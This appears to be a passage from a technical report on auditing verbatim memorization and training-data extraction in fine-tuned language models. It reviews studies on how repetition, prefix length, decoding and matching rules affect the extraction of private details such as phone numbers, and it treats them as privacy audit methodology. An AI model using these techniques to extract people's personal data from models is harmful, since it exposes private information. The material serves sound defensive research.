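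Multiple attempts matter because an attacker can often tell when one has succeeded. For example, someone who gets 20 different phone numbers out of the firm's model can ring them all to check whether any is correct.

Random sampling can extract many more targets than greedy decoding. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 Enron emails that were in Pythia's training data, using 50-token prefixes and 50-token targets. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the targets from the model with 2.8 billion parameters and 3.07% from the one with 12 billion. With unlimited attempts, random sampling would extract 9.04% and 16.07%, respectively. It would not extract the rest because the researchers used top-k sampling with $k=40$, which allows only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. A target with any token outside the top 40 has zero probability.

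With only a few attempts, the greedy rate can be too high instead. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the share of targets with at least a 50% chance of appearing approached the greedy rate only at about 17 attempts. Greedy decoding produces the same output every time, even if an ordinary user who samples at random would rarely get it.

The choice of test can also change which model looks riskier. Pythia 1B had a higher extraction rate under greedy decoding than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under random sampling at every number of attempts. When Hayes and colleagues used repeated phone numbers as targets, the gap between the greedy and sampled rates widened with the number of repetitions. An audit that uses only greedy decoding may therefore understate the risk most for heavily repeated passages.

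The sampling settings also affect the measurement. A higher temperature spreads probability over more tokens, while top-k and nucleus sampling cut off the least probable ones. The firm should compute $p_z$ under the settings its drafting tool uses.

### How target length changes the result

Suppose the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99. Longer targets still become much harder to reproduce:

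| Target length | Chance in one attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance | Per-token probability needed for an even chance in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.61 | 4 | 0.986 |
| 200 tokens | 0.13 | 21 | 0.9965 |
| 500 tokens | 0.007 | 455 | 0.9986 |

Longer targets need more repetitions, as the last column shows. For the same chance of extraction, the average loss per token must be ten times lower on a 500-token target than on a 50-token one, and repetition lowers that loss. Real passages are also less evenly predictable than this example. Once a legal notice is under way, most of its tokens are easy to predict, but a few, such as a date or the name of a court, are hard. A longer target usually contains more hard tokens, and a single token with a probability of 0.1 cuts the chance of extracting the whole target by a factor of ten.

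Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, measured how length and repetition interact. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages, mixed with book excerpts that they repeated up to 128 times. There were 500 different excerpts at each repetition count. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of an excerpt and looked for the longest continuation that greedy decoding reproduced perfectly:

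| Repetitions | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens |
| 16 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 32 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| 64 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| 128 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

No model reproduced 50 tokens after fewer than eight repetitions. The table shows extreme cases, and each entry for the two smaller models comes from one to four excerpts. The largest model was much more consistent, reproducing 8,000 tokens perfectly for 248 of the 500 excerpts after 128 repetitions. Length may therefore offer little protection against greedy decoding once a large model has learned a passage thoroughly.

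Random sampling can give a different result from greedy decoding on long passages. On 500-token targets with 128 repetitions, the 8B model's average perplexity (the exponential of its loss per token) was 1.012, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.988. At that level, sampling would reproduce a 500-token target roughly once in 400 attempts, although the model's greedy outputs were almost identical to the originals. The firm therefore needs to test long passages with both greedy decoding and random sampling.

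### The fill-in-the-middle experiment

Changing the target length can reverse a comparison between two ways of training. In standard training, a model learns to predict each token from the text before it. Fill-in-the-middle training cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle part to the end, so the model learns to write it from the text on both sides. Developers use this format for tasks such as completing code in the middle of a file.

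In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) compared the formats by training two 3-billion-parameter models on the same data. About 95% of the data was web text, and the rest was book excerpts of 4,096 tokens each. They removed duplicates and divided the excerpts into 12 groups of 2,810, spreading easily predicted excerpts evenly across the groups. They then repeated each group a different number of times (1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 16, 24, 32, 48, 64, 96 or 128).

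The extraction test covered ten places in each excerpt. At each place, the model received 100 tokens, and the test measured the probability it gave to the next 32, the target. A target counted as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%. The standard model had 3,279 extractable targets and the fill-in-the-middle model had 2,230, out of about 337,000 each. But in the group with 128 repetitions, the fill-in-the-middle model had more.

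They then repeated the comparison with targets of 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens. The longer the target, the more repetitions the fill-in-the-middle model needed to overtake the standard one, partly because a fixed threshold becomes stricter as the target grows. To reach the 0.1% threshold, the tokens of a 20-token target need a geometric mean probability of about 0.71, while those of a 50-token target need 0.87. The standard model gave very high probabilities to more of the long continuations, whereas the fill-in-the-middle model more often gave moderate ones, which are enough only for short targets.

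Von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that this is because repetition worked differently in the two formats. The standard model was trained on the same sequence in the same order every time. The fill-in-the-middle model was trained on a different division of the excerpt at each repetition, so 128 copies of an excerpt gave it fewer than 128 presentations of any one prefix and target. This explanation fits the results, though they could not trace which divisions contributed to which extraction. The smaller models they trained as a check produced too few exact extractions for a useful comparison.

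### Prefix length and position

A longer prefix usually makes extraction easier. Carlini and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the 50-token targets in their sample after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token prefix. They deliberately included a large share of repeated text in the sample, so these rates do not apply to the training data as a whole.

This is probably because more text narrows down the possible continuations. In the firm's emails, hundreds of different numbers follow the words "you can reach me on". If the prompt also includes the refund customer's name and order number, only his number follows in the training data.

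Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, found the same tendency in three newer instruction-tuned models. They measured the probabilities of 32-token targets from 50,000 passages of web text after prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens. Longer prefixes raised the probabilities in all three models.

They also tested what happens when other text comes before the prefix, as when a chatbot looks up a document before answering. For each passage, they added either the most or the least relevant document from a collection of about 68,000. The added document moved more targets below the extraction threshold than above it, but some targets passed only when it was there. It made less difference when the prefix was longer. The threshold was a probability of only about one in nine million, so many targets that passed would be impractical to extract. Even so, the firm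 should test its model both with the prefix alone and with the instructions and help pages that the drafting tool normally adds.

Xu and colleagues found an exception in their two smaller models, where a short prefix from the very beginning of a training sequence worked better than a longer one. Extraction fell sharply when the prefix started even 64 or 128 tokens later, and using a longer prefix only partly made up for the loss. Von Arx and Dieudonné also found much more memorization at the start of their excerpts than at random places within them.

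Both experiments trained models from scratch on long excerpts, so they may not predict how a model fine-tuned on short emails behaves. But they show that testing only the first 100 tokens of each document can give a misleading extraction rate for the rest of the document. The firm's footers come at the ends of emails, so the firm should take prefixes from there too.

A 450-token prefix is useful for finding out what a model has memorized, but few outsiders could supply one from a private email. If the model produces the refund customer's number only when prompted with 450 tokens of his own correspondence, a stranger is unlikely to get it, though a colleague with access to part of the thread might.

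### Why short targets mislead

The shorter the target, the more often a model can complete it simply because the text is predictable. After "please do not hesitate to", almost any model trained on English will write "contact us". A high extraction rate on 10-token targets may therefore be weak evidence of memorization.

Some prompts can produce verbatim matches without memorization, whatever the passage length. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat passages of 50 tokens word for word. It succeeded on 70.1% of the passages that were in its training data and 70.6% of those that were not. Without the second group, the 70.1% could have been mistaken for a high rate of extraction from the training data.

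Matched controls expose the problem in both cases, and Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal procedure, known as a conformal test. The tester collects $N$ controls that resemble the training passages in source, format and length. Every passage then gets a score under the same procedure, such as the probability $p_z$. The conformal p-value of a training passage $s$ is

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\#\{\text{controls that score at least as high as } s\}}{N+1}$$

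If the firm has 999 controls and four of them score at least as high as the passage, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The tester chooses an acceptable false-positive rate $\alpha$ in advance and claims memorization only if $\hat p(s)\le\alpha$.

If the model had never seen the passage, its score would come from the same distribution as the controls' scores and would be equally likely to fall at any rank among the $N+1$ scores. The chance that it ranks in the top five of 1,000 would then be at most 0.5%. This holds for any shape of distribution, but only if the controls are comparable to the passage.

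### The Wikipedia results

Cooper and colleagues tried this on the base version of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. Their controls were 5,000 passages from articles dated 2024, after the training data ended. They used 50-token prefixes and greedy decoding.

With 10-token targets, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages. It also completed 91 of the 5,000 controls, so the false-positive floor, the lowest false-positive rate certifiable from the controls for this test, was $(1+91)/5{,}001$, or 1.84%. The model therefore completed text it could not have memorized about a quarter as often as it completed training passages. With 50-token targets, it completed only 0.74% of the training passages, but the floor fell to 0.04% because the model completed only one control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

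Probabilities show the contrast more clearly than a yes-or-no result. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token target needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, whereas a 50-token target needed only 0.0000089. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues estimated the share of passages memorized at 1.06% with 10-token targets and 2.64% with 50-token targets. The longer targets had a lower raw extraction rate but gave stronger evidence of memorization.

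Less formal comparisons support the same conclusion. Hayes and colleagues ran their test on 10,000 emails that Pythia 2.8B had not seen. Only 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails in the model's training data.

A phone number is an exception to the warning about short targets. It may take only a few tokens, but there are so many possible numbers that a model is very unlikely to guess one. Controls are still useful, because a model that has learned the local area code has fewer digits left to guess. The firm could compare the refund customer's number with made-up numbers with the same area code.

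### Choosing controls for private data

The firm can use emails that arrived after it collected its training data as controls for the body of an email, but not for the footer, which is the same in the new emails. To test the footer, the firm can also prompt the base model. If only the fine-tuned model can complete the footer, fine-tuning caused the difference. Carlini and colleagues ran a similar check by giving their prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the targets, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size that had trained on them.

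Controls that overlap with the training data make the test too strict, because they raise the score a passage has to beat. Controls that are harder to predict than the training passages lower that score, which makes ordinary predictability look like memorization. If the firm compared its polite, formulaic replies with technical reports, almost every reply would seem memorized.

With 199 controls, the lowest false-positive rate the test can certify is 1 in 200. This rate applies to each passage separately, so a firm that tests 1,000 passages at this level should expect up to about five false alarms on average. A tester who tries 40 prefixes for the refund customer's number and keeps the best score needs to do the same for each control number.

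### Memorized text that nobody could extract

A passage can meet this standard and still be practically impossible to extract, as the book passages in Llama 3.1 70B show. Cooper and colleagues compared each book with a control, a later book by the same author published after the model's training data ended. They removed quotations of older text from the control, such as the repeated quotations of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in the control for *The Hunger Games*. They set the threshold at the highest probability of any remaining 50-token target, rounded up.

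The thresholds for four books ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. A target with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would need about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

For *The Da Vinci Code*, targets above the threshold covered 68.5% of the book, but targets with a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3%. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text whose probability is too high for predictability to explain and that someone could realistically generate. To apply this definition, the firm would need to choose a number of attempts in advance, perhaps based on how many requests its system allows one user to make. Membership scores and other probes are better suited to memorized text that is unlikely to appear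 within that many attempts.

### Exact, contained and near-verbatim matches

The simplest matching rule requires the output to match the target token for token. It rarely produces a false match on a long target, but it misses obvious copies. If the model writes a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one, the test records a failure. Carlini and colleagues looked at passages that occurred thousands of times in the training data but that their model had apparently failed to memorize. Many of its outputs were mostly correct and differed only in unimportant characters.

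A looser rule counts the target as extracted if it appears anywhere in a longer output. This catches cases where the model adds a greeting or a blank line first, and it suits phone numbers, which can appear at any position. It still misses copies with small changes. Longer outputs also give short, common phrases more chances to appear, so the controls need outputs of the same length.

The tester can also search the whole training collection for the output. For passages with 100 copies, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared after their prompt somewhere in the training data. The two figures can differ because the same prefix can have several continuations. In the returns desk's footer, for example, a tester who expected the new address could still identify the old one as training text by searching all the firm's emails.

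Near-verbatim rules accept a limited number of differences. One way to count them is to compare the texts position by position, but a single extra token then shifts everything after it and makes the rest look wrong. Edit distance allows for insertions and deletions and avoids this. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, allowed up to five edits in a 50-token target. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data:

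| Test | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | at least 2.57% |

The strictest test therefore found less than a quarter as many matches as the loosest. On 5,000 control passages from later articles, the rates stayed close to zero under every rule, so looser criteria alone do not explain the extra matches.

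The near-verbatim probability is harder to compute because it is the sum of the probabilities of every acceptable variant. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens in a 50-token target. Estimating the sum by random sampling could take about 100,000 outputs per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead used beam search, which kept the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step. They then added up the probabilities of the finished continuations that were close enough to the target. This gives a lower bound on the near-verbatim probability and takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

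In their results on *The Great Gatsby*, exact matching missed 1,606 passages in Llama 2 70B that passed the 0.1% threshold when the researchers allowed five edits. For 1,289 of them, the probability of an exact match was zero. In one case the only difference was a space after a dash, and the near-verbatim probability was 0.777.

However, near-verbatim matching can count a secret as extracted when the output gets it wrong. An output that reproduces 48 tokens of an email but gets two digits of the phone number wrong would pass a five-edit rule, although it does not reveal the number. For phone numbers, the firm should ignore spaces and hyphens but require every digit to be correct. None of these rules detects a paraphrase that reveals a confidential price or product plan.

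Some researchers measure overlap with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of tokens that two texts share in the same order. The shared tokens need not be adjacent, so unrelated texts also score above zero, about 0.18 in the data that Xu and colleagues used. Von Arx and Dieudonné counted a score of at least 0.5 as high overlap. ROUGE-L is useful for measuring partial recovery, but a high score does not mean that the text was copied verbatim.

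### What an audit report must state

Two audits of the same model can produce very different rates without either being wrong, so a reader needs to know the settings. For the firm's model, the entries might look like this:

| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | The fine-tuned model after three epochs, and the base model for comparison |
| Passages | 50 chosen at random from each band of copy counts, with near-duplicates listed separately |
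| Prefix | The 50 tokens before the target, with and without the drafting tool's usual instructions |
| Target | 50 tokens under this model's tokenizer, or the complete number for phone numbers |
| Decoding | Greedy, and top-k sampling with $k=40$ and temperature 1 |
| Attempts | At least a 95% chance of one success in 1,000 attempts, which requires $p_z$ of about 0.003 |
| Matching rule | Exact tokens, with a separate rate for up to five edits; all digits correct for phone numbers |
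| Controls | 999 later emails that share no long passages with the training files, their extraction rate and the chosen false-positive rate |

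## Extraction at known repetition counts

Suppose the firm groups passages from its own emails by copy count and plots the share of each group that its model reproduces. The most repeated passages would be legal wording, signatures and the stock apology for a late parcel, while the least repeated would be sentences that customers wrote themselves. The share would almost certainly rise with copy count, but the firm could not tell how much of the rise came from repetition, because its most repeated passages are also its most predictable.

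To avoid this problem, experimenters collect similar passages that the model has not seen, assign each one a copy count at random, and add it to the training data that many times. Because the counts are random, the groups should not differ systematically in how famous, simple or formulaic their passages are. If the groups with more copies have higher extraction rates, the repetition is the likely cause.

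### Fame, simplicity and format

Natural copy counts correlate with other properties that make text easy to predict, such as fame. In the classic texts that Nik Khah studied, a model's loss showed strong signs of exposure only for sentences with more than roughly a thousand copies. Those sentences were famous lines, so their low loss could have come from exposure or from whatever makes a famous line easy to predict.

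Extraction rates can fall as repetition increases if the less repeated text is simpler. Carlini and colleagues tested T5, a family of models that fill in deleted tokens, on text from its training data. The models perfectly restored passages with 138 to 158 copies at least 6.2% of the time, but passages with 159 to 196 copies less than 5.1% of the time. Most passages in the less repeated group consisted mainly of whitespace.

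Format distorts the other end of the curve, where counts are low. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, the full paper on the Stanford injection experiments, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) examined rare training sequences that Pythia 6.9B could reproduce. They sorted these by hand and found that 54% were templates whose variable parts usually appeared in the prompt. Another 17% followed a pattern such as an ordered list of numbers, and 8% combined frequent patterns. The remaining 21% were variants of other text in the data with different spacing or punctuation, so an exact search had undercounted them. A curve drawn from natural counts would show all of these as memorized after very few copies.

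Huang and colleagues tested the effect of a single presentation by inserting new sequences into one batch and then continuing training. With 128 examples in the batch, Pythia 6.9B reproduced at most about 12 consecutive tokens, and larger batches gave shorter runs. Fine-tuning often uses batches smaller than 128, which give each example more weight in the training step, so the result does not rule out extracting a sequence that a model saw only once during fine-tuning.

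Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted text in the pretraining data of *Hubble*, a set of language models. They randomized how many times each text appeared because, in natural data, it is hard to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because it was simple or because it was repeated.

### Two curves from natural duplicates

The two best-known curves of extraction against repetition count come from natural duplicates in pretraining data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured how often models produce training text without a prompt. They generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and searched it for 100-character sequences that also occurred in the training data. They then calculated how often a sequence with a given number of copies in the training data would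 appear in a volume of output as large as that data.

The models generated sequences with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as sequences with one copy. A model that generated sequences in proportion to their frequency in the data would do so only ten times as often. At every repetition count, the models generated sequences far less often than they occurred in the data, and they hardly ever generated sequences with a single copy. Generation rose just as steeply with repetition for longer and shorter sequences and for several sampling methods.

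If the relationship is a power law, a 1,000-fold increase in the generation rate for ten times the copies means an exponent of 3, so each doubling of the copy count multiplies the rate by eight. However, Kandpal and colleagues also found that training for twice as many epochs only about tripled the rate, at every copy count, even though both changes double the number of times a passage is presented in training. The effects may differ because passages with many natural copies are also easier to generate, which would exaggerate the effect of copy count, or because an extra epoch also repeats all the competing text.

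Carlini and colleagues instead measured the share of 50-token targets that GPT-Neo models completed in the standard greedy test. Between 2 and about 900 copies, each doubling of the copy count raised this share by about the same number of percentage points.

The two results are compatible because a generation rate that starts close to zero can keep multiplying for a long time, while the share of passages extracted cannot exceed 100%, so its growth has to slow. For the firm, the unprompted rate is closer to what ordinary users might come across by accident, and the prompted share is closer to what someone who already has part of an email could get.

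### Web pages copied 2 to 30 times

Borec, Sadler and Schlangen (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization*, controlled how many times each text appeared in the fine-tuning data. They took about 500,000 files from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages with duplicates already removed. They chose 280 files to appear twice, another 280 to appear three times, and so on up to 30 times. They fine-tuned two GPT-Neo models, with 125 million and 350 million parameters, for one epoch, updating only the attention layers.

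The description of the data contains an inconsistency. A file that appears $n$ times has $n-1$ extra copies, so the design should add

$$280\times(1+2+\dots+29)=280\times435=121{,}800$$

extra copies. Borec and colleagues give the number as about 180,000. The order of the levels is presumably right either way, but the exact copy counts are less certain than they look.

For each duplicated file, the model received the first 150 tokens and continued until it produced an end marker or 512 tokens. Borec and colleagues counted an extraction only if the output matched the original text exactly. These are the greedy rates, with the rates for one form of random sampling below them:

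| Model and decoding | 5 copies | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M, greedy | 0% | 0% | 10% | 69% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-Neo 350M, greedy | 0% | 10% | 35% | 75% | 93% | 99% |
| GPT-Neo 125M, nucleus 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 37% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-Neo 350M, nucleus 0.8 | 0% | 5% | 26% | 59% | 84% | 95% |

The base models had been trained on The Pile, which also contains web pages, so they may have seen some of these files before. No files were extracted at five copies, which suggests that any earlier exposure was not enough by itself.

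The smaller model's extraction rate rose from 10% to 69% between 15 and 20 copies. If the experiment had tested only 10 and 30 copies, it would have shown a jump from nothing to nearly everything. The two models are harder to compare because Borec and colleagues trained the larger one with batches of 4 files and the smaller one with batches of 16, so the larger model took about four times as many steps.

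Borec and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to test whether random sampling prevents extraction. They used nucleus sampling, which draws the next token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, called top-p. They expected the randomness to make the model depart from the memorized text. It did so somewhat at intermediate copy counts, but at 30 copies it lowered the extraction rate only from 99% to 93% or 95%.

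This happens because repetition changes the probabilities that the sampling uses. If the correct next token has a probability of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, that token is the only one in the set. If every token in a passage is above the threshold, the passage comes out the same every time, as it would under greedy decoding. If the firm's drafting tool uses nucleus sampling, it will offer the least protection to the passages that the model has learned best.

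### Email addresses and phone numbers copied 1 to 50 times

Noor and colleagues planted short private details instead of whole files. Their fine-tuning data contained 75,000 ordinary examples: 20,000 news items to sort by topic, 20,000 pairs of sentences to compare in meaning, and 35,000 texts from which the model had to list the personal details. To these they added 800 records, each ending in an email address or phone number, at six copy counts:

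| Copies of each record | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different records | 200 | 150 | 150 | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| Training examples added | 200 | 300 | 750 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters: LLaMA-3.2-1B from Meta, and Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-1B and VaultGemma-1B from Google. Google pretrained VaultGemma with a formal privacy guarantee, which does not cover data added in fine-tuning. They trained all four for three epochs with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. They repeated each run with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data.

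In the test, the model received the text before the missing detail, with an instruction to complete it. An extraction counted if the right address or number appeared anywhere in the greedy output. With ordinary training, without the privacy measures that Noor and colleagues also tried, the average rates were:

| Model | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
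| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

At ten copies, the rates range from zero to 88%. Noor and colleagues tested random sampling by drawing ten outputs for each record and counting a success if any contained the detail. LLaMA's rate at ten copies was 60.8% and Gemma-3's at 50 copies was 52.9%, both slightly below their rates with greedy decoding.

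Each column of the table contains different records, so one group could by chance hold easier ones. The experiment described at the start of this report avoids this problem by using the same 50 records at every count. It required separate fine-tuning runs because one model cannot be trained on a record both exactly once and exactly ten times. Gemma-2-2B's extraction rate was 90% at ten copies, 95% at 20 and 98% at 50. Of the 50 records, 49 went from not extracted at low counts to extracted by 50 copies. The rates are close to those in the Gemma-2-2B row above. The largest difference is at five copies, 36% against 46.9%, and with only 50 records chance could explain it.

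The models' ranking by extraction rate depends on how they were fine-tuned. In a separate set of runs, Noor and colleagues chose the training settings for each model by its performance on the three tasks. At ten copies, the extraction rates were 69% for LLaMA, 94% for Gemma-2, 94% for Gemma-3 and 96% for VaultGemma. Gemma-3's rate had risen from 1% to 94% at the same copy count, and VaultGemma, the most resistant model in the table, had the highest rate. The firm therefore cannot use a published table to find a safe number of copies for its model.

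### Fitting a curve

A fitted curve lets the firm estimate the rate at counts nobody tested, such as the refund customer's 40 copies. Extraction rates make an S-shape, flat near 0% and near 100% and steep in between, and log-odds can turn that shape into something close to a straight line. The log-odds of a rate $E$ are the natural logarithm of the share extracted divided by the share not extracted. They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above. The simplest model makes them rise by a constant amount $\beta$ each time the copy count $c$ doubles:

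$$\ln\frac{E(c)}{1-E(c)}=\beta\,\log_2\frac{c}{c_{50}}$$

Here $c_{50}$ is the count at which the model reproduces half the passages.

The following is a calculation from Noor and colleagues' figures, which they did not make themselves. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, the rates on the steep part of the curve give:

| Copies | Extraction rate | Log-odds | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.4% | −1.63 | |
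| 10 | 64.4% | 0.59 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 94.7% | 2.88 | 2.3 |

The two gains are almost equal, so a straight line fits well over this range. The log-odds are $-1.63$ at five copies and rise by 2.2 per doubling, so they reach zero, where half the records are extracted, after 0.73 of a doubling. That is $5\times2^{0.73}$, or about 8.3 copies. With 120 to 150 records in each group, sampling error alone gives a range of about 7.5 to 9 copies.

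For the counts not used in the fit, the line predicts a rate of 1.0% at two copies, where the observed rate was 0.2%, and 99.7% at 50 copies, where it was 100%. A count with an observed rate of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so it cannot be used in a hand calculation like this one. Logistic regression can use all the counts because it works with the numbers of successes and failures.

Interpolating between the two tested counts nearest to 50% gives similar estimates for the other models. VaultGemma never reached 50%, so its estimate is a short extrapolation.

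| Model | Log-odds per doubling | Copies for half-extraction | Presentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.1 | 5 | 16 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2.3 | 8 | 25 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2.2 | 43 | 129 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 1.9 | 53 | 159 |

The curves for all four models are nearly equally steep, but their halfway points differ tenfold. If that pattern holds more widely, a firm that finds the halfway point for its own model can estimate how quickly the risk grows around it. For a number that appears 40 times, these curves give about 31% for VaultGemma, 44% for Gemma-3 and more than 94% for the other two.

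The same formula might reconcile the two curves from natural duplicates. When the rate is very low, it nearly equals the odds, and LLaMA's slope multiplies both by about 9.5 for each doubling of the copies, or 1,800 for a tenfold increase. This growth is comparable to the factor of 1,000 that Kandpal and colleagues found. Near its middle, the S-shaped curve is close to a straight line against the logarithm of the count, as in Carlini and colleagues' results. Their line is much less steep, covering hundreds of copies where LLaMA needed only 5 to 20. A mixture of easy and hard passages would produce this gentler slope, because each kind would rise steeply at a different count and the average would climb slowly. This is only a plausible reading, because the three studies measured different things.

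The formula does not hold in every case. In Borec and colleagues' results for GPT-Neo 350M, the log-odds rise by about 1.6 for every five additional copies between 10 and 25, so a straight line fits better against the plain count than against its logarithm. A fitted curve is safest to use between tested counts and becomes riskier far beyond them.

### Comparing the two fine-tuning experiments

LLaMA-3.2-1B reached half-extraction at about 25 presentations of a text (copies multiplied by epochs), compared with 17 to 19 for the GPT-Neo models. Counting only copies makes LLaMA look about twice as vulnerable, at about 8 copies versus 17 to 19, because it trained for three epochs and the GPT-Neo models trained for one.

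Two levels of the experiments line up exactly. Five copies over three epochs make 15 presentations, and ten copies make 30:

| Model | 15 presentations | 30 presentations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 10% | 99% |
| GPT-Neo 350M | 35% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 47% | 88% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 1% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% |

The GPT-Neo models had the harder task because they had to reproduce the rest of a web page, not just one address or number. However, their learning rate started 50 times higher than the one Noor and colleagues used, so each presentation could change the model more. The conversion removes one difference between the experiments but leaves several others, so the table cannot show which model memorizes more readily.

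Even the conversion is approximate, because it treats a second copy and a second epoch as equivalent. Kandpal and colleagues' finding on epochs gives reason to doubt that they always are. The firm should therefore report copies and epochs separately, along with their product.

### Copy counts that share a training run

Each experiment tested all its copy counts in a single fine-tuning run. This saves a lot of computing, but the rate at two copies then comes from a model that also saw other passages 30 or 50 times. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, tested whether this matters. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite rough emails and planted emails that each contained a four-digit code. Some runs mixed codes that appeared 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 times. In others, every code appeared the same number of times.

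Codes with two copies left a clear trace when the run also contained more heavily repeated codes, and none when all the codes had two copies. The difference was larger for GPT-OSS-20B, which the researchers fine-tuned to classify bank customers' questions. They ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigned to each. The median rank of a correct code with four copies was about 970 when every code in the run had four copies, and 1 in mixed runs.

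One possible explanation for this is that the heavily repeated emails teach the model the format, leaving only the digits to learn. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea with Qwen3-4B by measuring codes with eight copies each, alone and with two kinds of additional codes. With no additions, the median rank was about 2,700. Adding 64 other codes eight times each improved it to about 70, but adding 512 different codes once each worsened it to about 4,500. Seeing the format more often was therefore not enough to improve the rank, but the test with 512 codes used only one run, so it does not settle the explanation.

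A mixed run resembles the firm's situation more than a run with a single copy count does, because the firm's emails contain both a footer with 18,000 copies and numbers that appear once. But a low count that looks risky in a mixed run may look safe in a run without heavy repetition, and if the firm removes its footers before training, the mixed run will match its data less closely. A few additional runs in which every planted passage has the same low count would show how much the heavy repetition affects the results.

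All the groups in one run also depend on the same final weights, so if that run happens to memorize strongly, the whole curve moves up. Six points from one run are therefore not six independent results, and an experiment needs several seeds.

### Why the first extraction is a poor summary

Noor and colleagues report the lowest copy count at which any detail was extracted, but only as a description, because a single record can decide it. For LLaMA, this count was two or five, depending on the seed. The average extraction rate at two copies was 0.2% across three runs of 150 records each, which corresponds to one extraction in 450 tests. That one extraction lowered the apparent threshold from five copies to two in the run where it occurred.

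The number also depends on the size of the test. Suppose the true rate at some copy count is 1%. A test of 50 passages will find at least one extraction 39% of the time, and a test of 200 will do so 87% of the time:

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx0.39,\qquad 1-0.99^{200}\approx0.87$$

A more careful audit will therefore tend to report a lower threshold for the same model, and a firm could get a higher, more reassuring one by testing less. Making more attempts per record also tends to lower the reported threshold. With ten random samples per record instead of one greedy output, the first extraction for Gemma-3 fell from 10 or 20 copies to two, again because of a single success.

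The first tested count with at least 50% extraction was much steadier. It was ten copies with every seed for LLaMA and Gemma-2, and 50 for Gemma-3. But this measure can only equal a tested count, so LLaMA and Gemma-2 have the same threshold even though their interpolated halfway points are about 8 and 5. The interpolated point, with an error range, is a better summary of the curve's position, but it is a poor guide to safety because a firm would hardly accept half its customers' numbers being extracted. To judge safety, the firm needs the extraction rate at the repetition counts its customers' numbers actually have, and an upper limit wherever the observed rate is zero.

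### How many passages a test needs

A result of zero leaves more room than it appears to. If the true extraction rate is $p$ and the passages are independent, the chance that none of $n$ passages comes out is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a zero is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, a firm that tests 80 passages and extracts none can conclude only that the true extraction rate is probably below about 3.7%.

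| Passages tested, none extracted | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
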